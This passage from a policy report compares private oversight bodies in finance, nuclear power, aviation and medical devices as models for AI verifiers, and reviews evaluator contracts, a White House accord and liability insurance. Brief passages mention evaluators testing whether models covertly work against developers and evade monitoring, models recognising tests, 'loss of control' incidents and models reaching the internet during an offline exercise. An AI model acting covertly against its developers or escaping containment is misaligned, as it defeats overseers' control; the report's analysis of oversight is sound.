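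The racing law is still in effect in most of the country (D'Angelo, 2026, *HISA Federal Litigation Update*). The dispute is back at the Supreme Court, where Oklahoma and other states have asked the justices to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision. The federal government is defending the law, and its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. Some critics of the law also argue that the authority's directors hold so much power that the Constitution requires the government to appoint them (Cato Institute, *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*), but the Fifth Circuit has rejected this argument.

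A similar dispute concerns the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers under SEC supervision. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA was probably violating the doctrine by expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so winning an appeal afterwards would have done little good. The court did not block FINRA's other disciplinary powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

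These cases suggest which features would help an AI scheme survive in court.

| Feature | How courts have treated it | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency can change the private body's rules | All three appeals courts accepted the racing authority's rule-making after Congress added this | Under Secretary approves each IVO's methods and sets minimum requirements |
| Agency approves serious penalties before they take effect | Its absence counted against the racing authority in the Fifth Circuit and against FINRA in Washington | IVOs impose no penalties; courts and the Secretary of Commerce decide |
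| Agency reviews disputed decisions | Enough for the Sixth Circuit when combined with power over the rules, but not for the Fifth | No appeal against an IVO's findings or its demands for records |
| Private body does not regulate its own competitors | Its absence helped doom the coal law of 1936 | IVOs must be independent of the AI industry |

By these standards, the FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe from legal challenge, even if the Supreme Court sides with the Fifth Circuit. An IVO can recommend a correction or refer a danger to the Secretary, but it cannot fine a developer or stop a release. Its right to demand records is the closest it comes to public power, because a developer that refuses risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The government would have to sue to collect that penalty, which makes the bill easier to defend. Congress could strengthen it further by letting developers take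 disputes over access to the Under Secretary for a quick decision.

A full regulatory market would be more vulnerable if private regulators could impose fines themselves, as Hadfield and Clark's proposal might allow. Congress could avoid the problem by letting private regulators only recommend fines, which an official would approve or reject after hearing from the company. The official would need enough expertise to disagree with a recommendation, since a court might not be satisfied with an agency that approved everything. California's and Connecticut's schemes carry less risk because they are voluntary and their IVOs cannot punish anyone. The federal doctrine also limits Congress rather than the states, although state constitutions have their own restrictions on private power.

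## Private bodies with delegated power in other industries

Governments have delegated oversight to private bodies for decades, in industries from stockbroking to nuclear power. The table compares four such arrangements, two of which use private bodies that have no competitors.

| | FINRA | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Boeing's certification unit | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
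| What it oversees | US brokerage firms | US nuclear power plants | Boeing's own aircraft | Medical devices, except most low-risk ones |
| Who gives it authority | Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The plants' owners | Federal Aviation Administration | National governments |
| Who pays | All member firms | All member companies | Boeing | The manufacturer that applies |
| What it can do | Write rules, fine, suspend and expel | Inspect and grade, with no legal power | Approve designs and certify aircraft | Grant or withdraw a certificate needed for sale |
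| Who can overrule it | Securities and Exchange Commission | Nobody, but the public regulator can shut a plant | Federal Aviation Administration | National authorities can ban a device or remove the body |
| Record | Mixed | Good, though it shares the credit | Poor before 2019, better since | Missed a major fraud, then struggled with a shortage |

### FINRA: a regulator that firms cannot leave

A firm that trades securities for the American public must by law join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so it cannot choose a more lenient regulator. FINRA's predecessor registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1939, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break the rules. The SEC oversees FINRA's rule-making, and firms and brokers can appeal penalties to the SEC.

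FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes an organisation far larger than any AI assessor. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered staff, and has operating revenue of about $1.7 billion. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators and the police.

Most of this revenue comes from fees that firms cannot withhold when they dislike a finding, much like a pooled levy on AI developers. FINRA also guards against the temptation to fine firms for the money. Its budget assumes it will have no fines to spend, and its board must approve any use of them (FINRA 2026). The fines are small, totaling $74.2 million in 2025 according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, about half of the $150 million that FINRA returned to its members in rebates. The rebates followed an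 unexpectedly busy year for trading, but a board without industry members might have spent more of that money on examiners.

FINRA has missed some very large frauds. In 2009 a special committee of its board reported that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff dropped the matter partly because they thought the investments he sold were outside their jurisdiction, and Stanford's $7 billion fraud continued until 2009.

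FINRA has also left many repeat offenders in the industry. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The study could not measure how much worse advisers would behave without FINRA, because every firm has to belong to it.

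FINRA's disciplinary cases fell by 22% in 2025 to 431, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). By FINRA's count, the number of firms fell by only about 2%, with 163 leaving and 98 joining. The drop in cases may mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

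On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident turned much of the public against every company that owned a reactor. By the end of the year, without any law requiring it, those companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know what good operators do and which shortcuts bad ones take. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the plant's chief executive and the heads of other nuclear companies but not with the public. Most executives dislike ranking last among their peers. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success to this involvement of chief executives, its exclusive focus on nuclear safety, its independence from its members,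 and the effect of its grades on insurance rates. Membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the 1979 accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These are measures of reliability rather than direct measures of safety, though an unexpected shutdown often means something has gone wrong.

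INPO deserves only part of the credit. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation of electricity markets and mergers between plant owners had raised reactors' performance by about 10%. INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had been growing for years, but neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

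Peer pressure also has limits. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board condemning its managers, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which recounts the episode, concludes that INPO could get the worst companies to improve only because the NRC backed it.

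The NRC now relies more heavily on INPO. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own, and has cited the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. Yet INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new types of reactor, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO says it is talking to many other newcomers, and some of them have good reasons to wait, since its methods were developed for large conventional plants. But most have never built a reactor and were not in the industry during the Three Mile Island accident, so this would be a poor time for the NRC to reduce its oversight.

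### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays these employees and controls their careers, even though they represent the FAA.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

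*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that the authorised employees had failed to pass on important information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 one authorised employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

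In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. Boeing also had no duty to disclose the simulator test. An AI verifier's duty to report should therefore cover whatever a reasonable official would want to know, including results that no regulation mentions.

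An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification in 2019 and concluded, more narrowly, that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. In this case, the FAA had the legal power to refuse the design but knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

Congress tightened the FAA's delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who will act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Congress also required an expert review. The resulting report, the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), contains 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

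These changes did not end production problems at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. That October the Transportation Department's inspector general reported, in *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), that the FAA was still slow to resolve complaints of undue pressure and had no criteria for deciding when Boeing should get back the powers it had lost.

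The most important of these powers was issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a particular aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had taken this power away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, as a trial, for some aircraft of both types (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA had found production quality comparable in both sets of weeks, so it returned the power to Boeing in full in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

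The trial was a sensible way to restore trust because it compared Boeing's work with the government's own. But Boeing knew who was doing the checks each week, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures. The trial also covered only the last check on finished aircraft, which is much easier to compare than a judgement about a new design. A similar trial would probably not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because every 737 MAX was built with it.

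The FAA has also used a milder penalty. It normally renews a manufacturer's authorisation for five years, but in 2022 it gave Boeing only three so it could check on promised improvements, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). It did the same in 2025. A shorter term could also be a mild penalty for an IVO.

### Europe's competing certifiers

A manufacturer that wants to sell a pacemaker in the European Union must first get a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays the one it chooses. Of the four cases, this is the most similar to the market that the FRONTIER Act would create for IVOs.

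Its worst failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women in some 65 countries received PIP implants. A British expert group reported in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel caused long-term illness.

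PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's business records or asked for tests on the finished implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually high numbers of ruptures.

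TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that the law had not required it to do more. In 2017 the EU's highest court largely agreed on the law, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, which opened the way to compensation for some of the women. Under the FRONTIER Act, people injured in a catastrophe could not sue an IVO for mere negligence.

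The EU responded with stricter rules in 2013 and a new regulation in 2017, which has applied since May 2021. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help assess each notified body, so a lenient national government can no longer designate one on its own. Notified bodies must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.

The regulation also makes it harder for manufacturers to shop for a favourable opinion. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused, and a notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application. Congress could copy these rules almost word for word for AI developers.

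The new rules created a serious shortage of notified bodies, because every one had to qualify again. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' trade association Team-NB, counts 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 42 in 2023. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). Hospitals could not do without the devices, so legislators extended the transition. They have done so several times, as A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes, and some older certificates now remain valid until the end of 2028.

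By February 2026, the 52 notified bodies under the new regulation had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The difference overstates the backlog, since some applications were refused or withdrawn and others were for changes to existing certificates. Still, when a certificate covered both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, about half of the notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue it, and another 31% took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers caused some of the delay by submitting incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete.

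Adding certifiers has neither spread the work evenly nor made certification consistent. Two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. The European Commission proposed another reform in December 2025 after an evaluation found that notified bodies were applying the same rules differently, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). Delay and expense also affect patients. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* describes a study which found that more than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules.

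The Commission's proposal would strengthen supervision of notified bodies, partly funded by fees, but loosen some of their checks on manufacturers. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* reports that notified bodies would make surprise visits only when safety data justified them or an authority requested them. Limiting surprise visits in this way would be unwise. PIP looked acceptable for a decade because it knew when its certifier was coming, and a company that hides evidence well will not produce the data that would trigger a visit. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026.

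### When one company's accident hurts the others

Nuclear companies cooperated after 1979 because they believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also gives them a financial reason to cooperate. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. In a commentary on insurance for AI, Reddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety.

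Fear of public anger probably mattered more than the money. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, too little to trigger contributions from other companies. The industry's main loss was new reactors, because orders dried up and regulation became more expensive.

Aircraft makers, by contrast, can gain from a competitor's safety failure. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, Boeing delivered fewer than half as many aircraft as the year before, and Airbus overtook it as the world's largest manufacturer. Airbus therefore had no commercial reason to inspect Boeing's software.

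Frontier AI developers resemble the aircraft makers more than the nuclear companies. Most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so a manager in Georgia lost nothing by showing a counterpart from Illinois how to run a plant. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, many of whom can change models within days, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. If one developer leaked its clients' files, its rivals would probably gain business. A disaster that killed thousands would be more like Three Mile Island, in that voters might turn against the whole industry. Developers therefore have some reason to cooperate on catastrophic risks, even if they have little on ordinary ones.

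Competition between companies can make it harder for a private safety body to work, as in the oil industry. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the presidential commission on the spill considered a safety body modelled on INPO to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). Its final report recommended one, but recognised that oil companies, unlike nuclear companies, guarded their technology from each other. The industry then set up a safety centre inside its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, which the commission had warned was too close to the industry for such a role.

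Congress could require AI developers to share the cost of one another's accidents. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $20 billion accident, and the law requires the responsible developer to pay the first $10 billion and the other four to pay $2.5 billion each. Each developer's expected bill for its rivals' accidents would be $100 million a year (four rivals, times 1%, times $2.5 billion). If joint inspections halved the risk, each would save $50 million a year on that bill alone, probably far more than its share of the inspection costs. The responsible developer would have to pay first, because a fund that paid for everything would reward carelessness.

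The developers would also need a safe way to exchange information. Ball points out that companies risk breaking competition law if they share safety research directly, and suggests that a public or private overseer act as the go-between. A designated private body could do this even if it had no other powers. The paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, is also optimistic about what developers can do together. But the nuclear industry had been through a frightening accident and had a strong regulator, and frontier AI has not yet had either.

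### A regulator that can see and act

Public officials stepped in in the cases that ended well, or at least stopped getting worse. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom after INPO's warnings had failed, and French inspectors exposed the implant maker PIP after its certifier missed the problem. Both had the power to act and their own sources of information. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and French surgeons were reporting ruptured implants directly to the authorities. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but relied on Boeing for its understanding of MCAS, so it did not ground the plane until after the second crash.

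A government overseeing frontier AI today would be closer to the FAA than to the NRC. The FRONTIER Act would let officials halt a dangerous model, but its unfunded office would depend on developers and IVOs for most of its information. The cheapest improvement would be to place a few government specialists inside each very large developer, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Placing four specialists at each of five developers would take only 20 people. The specialists should move to a different company every few years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff they watch.

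### Tests that somebody else can repeat

Repeatable tests make it possible to catch a careless or dishonest assessor, as they did with Gujarat's pollution auditors. A second inspector can count a nuclear plant's unexpected shutdowns, and a laboratory can compare the gel in an implant with the gel that regulators approved. FINRA processes an average of 885 billion market events a day, so it can re-examine a suspicious trade long afterwards. But someone has to run the tests, and nobody ordered the simple chemical test that could have exposed the implant maker PIP years earlier.

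The important question about the safety of the 737 MAX was a matter of judgement. Engineers could measure how far MCAS moved the tail, but the safety of the design depended on an assumption about how quickly surprised pilots would react. Boeing had a test result that contradicted this assumption, and either explained it away or ignored it.

Frontier AI raises both kinds of question, and even a repeatable test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. A government could still adapt the FAA's trial. Before relying on a newly licensed IVO, officials could have the IVO and a public institute assess the same model separately, with neither seeing the other's results. If the IVO missed serious weaknesses that the institute found, it would not be ready to work alone. For questions that depend on judgement, both teams should have to write down their main assumptions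 so that officials can see which ones are untested.

### Enough assessors, and a choice between them

Europe's shortage of assessors shows the risk of setting a short timetable. The EU adopted its new medical device regulation in 2017, and nine years later its notified bodies still take more than a year over many certificates, although theirs is an old profession with settled methods. The FRONTIER Act would allow only a year from the first suitable licence. When the EU's assessors were not ready by the deadline, legislators extended the old certificates because hospitals depended on the devices. Legislators would be at least as reluctant to penalise an AI company whose models run in millions of workplaces.

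INPO avoided a shortage of experienced staff by borrowing people from nuclear plants. An AI body could do the same for some tasks. An engineer on loan from one developer could review how another protects its model weights or investigates incidents, under rules barring the engineer from working on competing products for a time afterwards. Developers would be right to keep rivals' staff away from unreleased models, so IVOs would still have to train their own experts for the most sensitive tests.

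The four cases offer little support for competition between assessors. Hadfield and Clark expect it to produce better methods, while Scholl expects it to reward speed and low prices. INPO has the best record of the four and has no competitor. FINRA, whose record is weaker, has none either, so brokerage firms cannot avoid its examiners by hiring someone else. Notified bodies do compete, and the EU has spent more than a decade writing rules to limit the harm from that competition.

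Four cases are too few to establish whether a monopoly works better than competition. A monopoly can also become complacent, or so important that the government is afraid to replace it. Competition makes more sense when methods are new, and nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier model. A government could keep that benefit by licensing several IVOs but assigning them to developers, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors.

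## Other private arrangements for overseeing AI developers

No designated private body is assessing a frontier developer yet, so existing private oversight takes other forms. Developers have given evaluators access under contract, formed an association, adopted technical standards and promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Some researchers also propose requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Most of these arrangements are quicker to set up than a licensing scheme, but they usually leave the developer free to withdraw.

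### Contracts with outside evaluators

A contract binds the developer only to the evaluator that signed it, so the public cannot enforce it. The developer can also limit in advance what the evaluator may examine. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

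Anthropic has since agreed to much better terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Redactions are limited to things like customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Boero (2026) concludes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic could presumably still decline to renew the arrangement. METR has criticised the company publicly before, writing in May that one of its risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)).

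Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic itself is paying Accenture, and it conceded when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

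OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The tasks and terms differ a great deal.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward; test its monitoring again | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
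| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training to find faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

These terms fall short of the "employee-level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff the team may meet. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule will deter the employees with the most to reveal. OpenAI replies in Head Topics' *OpenAI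 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of the NPR report, that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that assessors can ask to meet other staff. Anthropic granted more access a month earlier, though it had no standards to follow either.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Such rules are needed because an assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the assessor Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

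*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, provided it has a fixed limit.

A contract evaluator that finds a serious failure can publish what its contract allows, or quit. No penalty follows automatically, so any punishment has to come from elsewhere. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

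Evaluators can fail too. OpenAI says a mistake let models reach the public internet during a supposedly offline exercise set up by Irregular, a security company that tests models. ITPro also links Irregular's mistakes to incidents at Meta and Anthropic. Because the firm was unlicensed, each client had to decide for itself whether to keep using it, whereas a licensing authority could have suspended it for all of them.

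### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company will have internal controls on its models, a team that checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

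The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX was by then listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
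| 31 December 2026 | Set out a timetable for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that these controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for work that takes two years.

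Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. A company that lied to customers or investors about having an auditor might face a lawsuit for deception, but one that openly abandoned the promise would face only embarrassment. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* include no requirement to publish the findings or send them to the government.

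The accord also lets companies choose their auditor and the auditor's methods (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. The criticism is still correct, and government designation is one way to address it.

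Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their new evaluators to the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX. OpenAI may need more than its four assessors to keep its promise in full. The accord covers controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, but the assessors' announced tasks mostly concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, so somebody else would have to check OpenAI's safeguards against its models helping with a biological weapon.

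### The developers' association and the standards bodies

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Four of them already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association with a similar purpose that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The members fund the forum, which publishes technical reports and helps them exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Outsiders never see most of that information.

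Unlike INPO, which inspects and grades nuclear plants, the Frontier Model Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and its harshest penalty for a failure is presumably expulsion. The Forum (2025) acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, that members often want different things from assessments, and that assessors' methods are inconsistent because technical standards are lacking. The Forum could usefully start by agreeing on the minimum access that every member will give an evaluator, since METR's terms at Anthropic differ from those at OpenAI.

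Standards bodies have more experience of writing common rules, but their rules do not bind companies by themselves. A developer that wants a certificate under ISO's standard for managing AI hires an accredited certifier to examine its procedures. Schellman issued one to Anthropic in January 2025. Customers can see the certificate but usually not the full audit report. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if the company stops following its procedures, but the company can keep selling its models. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a company is orderly, but very weak evidence about what its models could do if misused.

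The European bodies CEN and CENELEC, which work together, can have more effect because of the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally recognised one of their standards, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough. This presumption resembles the presumption of care in the May 2025 version of SB 813, except that it helps a company in dealings with regulators rather than in lawsuits by injured people. After a failure, public authorities investigate and impose any fines.

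The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in 2023, and they missed their 2025 deadline. The standards mainly cover risky uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, rather than catastrophes involving frontier models. The EU addresses those catastrophic risks largely through a separate code of practice.

### Compulsory insurance

Accounting bodies and insurers have begun to work together on AI. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a standard audit of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every quarter. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) would go much further. In its essay for AI Frontiers, it proposes compulsory liability insurance as a cure for the conflict of interest in letting developers hire their own verifiers. The mechanism has five steps:

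1. The law makes developers pay for certain harms and requires each to have insurance up to a set amount.
2. An insurer examines the developer and sets a premium based on the claims it expects.
3. The insurer offers a lower premium for better safeguards, or refuses to insure the developer without them.
4. The insurer keeps checking while the policy runs, because it will have to pay if the developer becomes careless.
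5. If the insurer has been too lenient, it pays the extra claims out of its own capital. If it has been too strict, a rival can offer the developer a better price.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer must have $1 billion of insurance and has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year and charges $12 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve the chance of a claim. The insurer could then charge $7 million and keep the same margin, so the developer would save $5 million a year in premiums by spending $2 million on the safeguard.

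A lenient insurer might assume the chance was already 0.5% and charge $7 million without the safeguard. It would win the client and lose an average of $3 million a year. A lenient IVO would also win the client, but it would lose nothing unless officials caught it.

An insurer may also pay for precautions that no single client would. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to value that extra protection, but a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer of several AI developers would have a similar reason to fund research into safeguards that all of them could use.

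LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), sent to a California working group, adds that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets developers choose their own precautions, since they often know best which ones are cheap and effective. Developers and their customers could divide liability by contract, but the contract could not remove their liability for harm to outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate.

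The developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that they might set up a mutual insurer if they had to share the cost of one another's disasters. Many of the largest American law firms own such mutuals, although they compete fiercely and could buy ordinary insurance. The comparison with law firms has limits, because an AI developer's rivals would probably need to see its technical secrets to judge the risk.

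### Where insurance stops working

Insurers have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the limit of the policy. A $10 million safeguard that halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster reduces the expected harm by $500 million. But an insurer that would never pay more than $1 billion saves only $500,000 on average, so it has no reason to insist on the safeguard. The limit would have to be $20 billion for the insurer's expected saving to match the safeguard's cost.

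The private insurance policy on an American nuclear site pays up to $500 million. No insurer sells cover on that scale for a single AI developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

Government could insure the largest losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. Such a fee is simple to administer, but two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if one had far better safeguards. The programme would also put taxpayers' money at stake instead of an insurer's, which removes much of the original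 appeal of using insurance.

Insurers lack the data to set reliable prices, even for losses they could afford. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. They therefore cannot price moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured, or adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. A legal requirement to insure would reduce adverse selection by bringing in safe developers too, but would not give insurers the missing information. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security.

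Because disasters are rare, an insurer can also charge far too little for years before it notices. Its managers would look successful and might collect their bonuses and retire before a disaster occurred. AIG had its own capital at risk when it sold protection against losses on mortgage securities before 2008, and the American government still had to rescue it.

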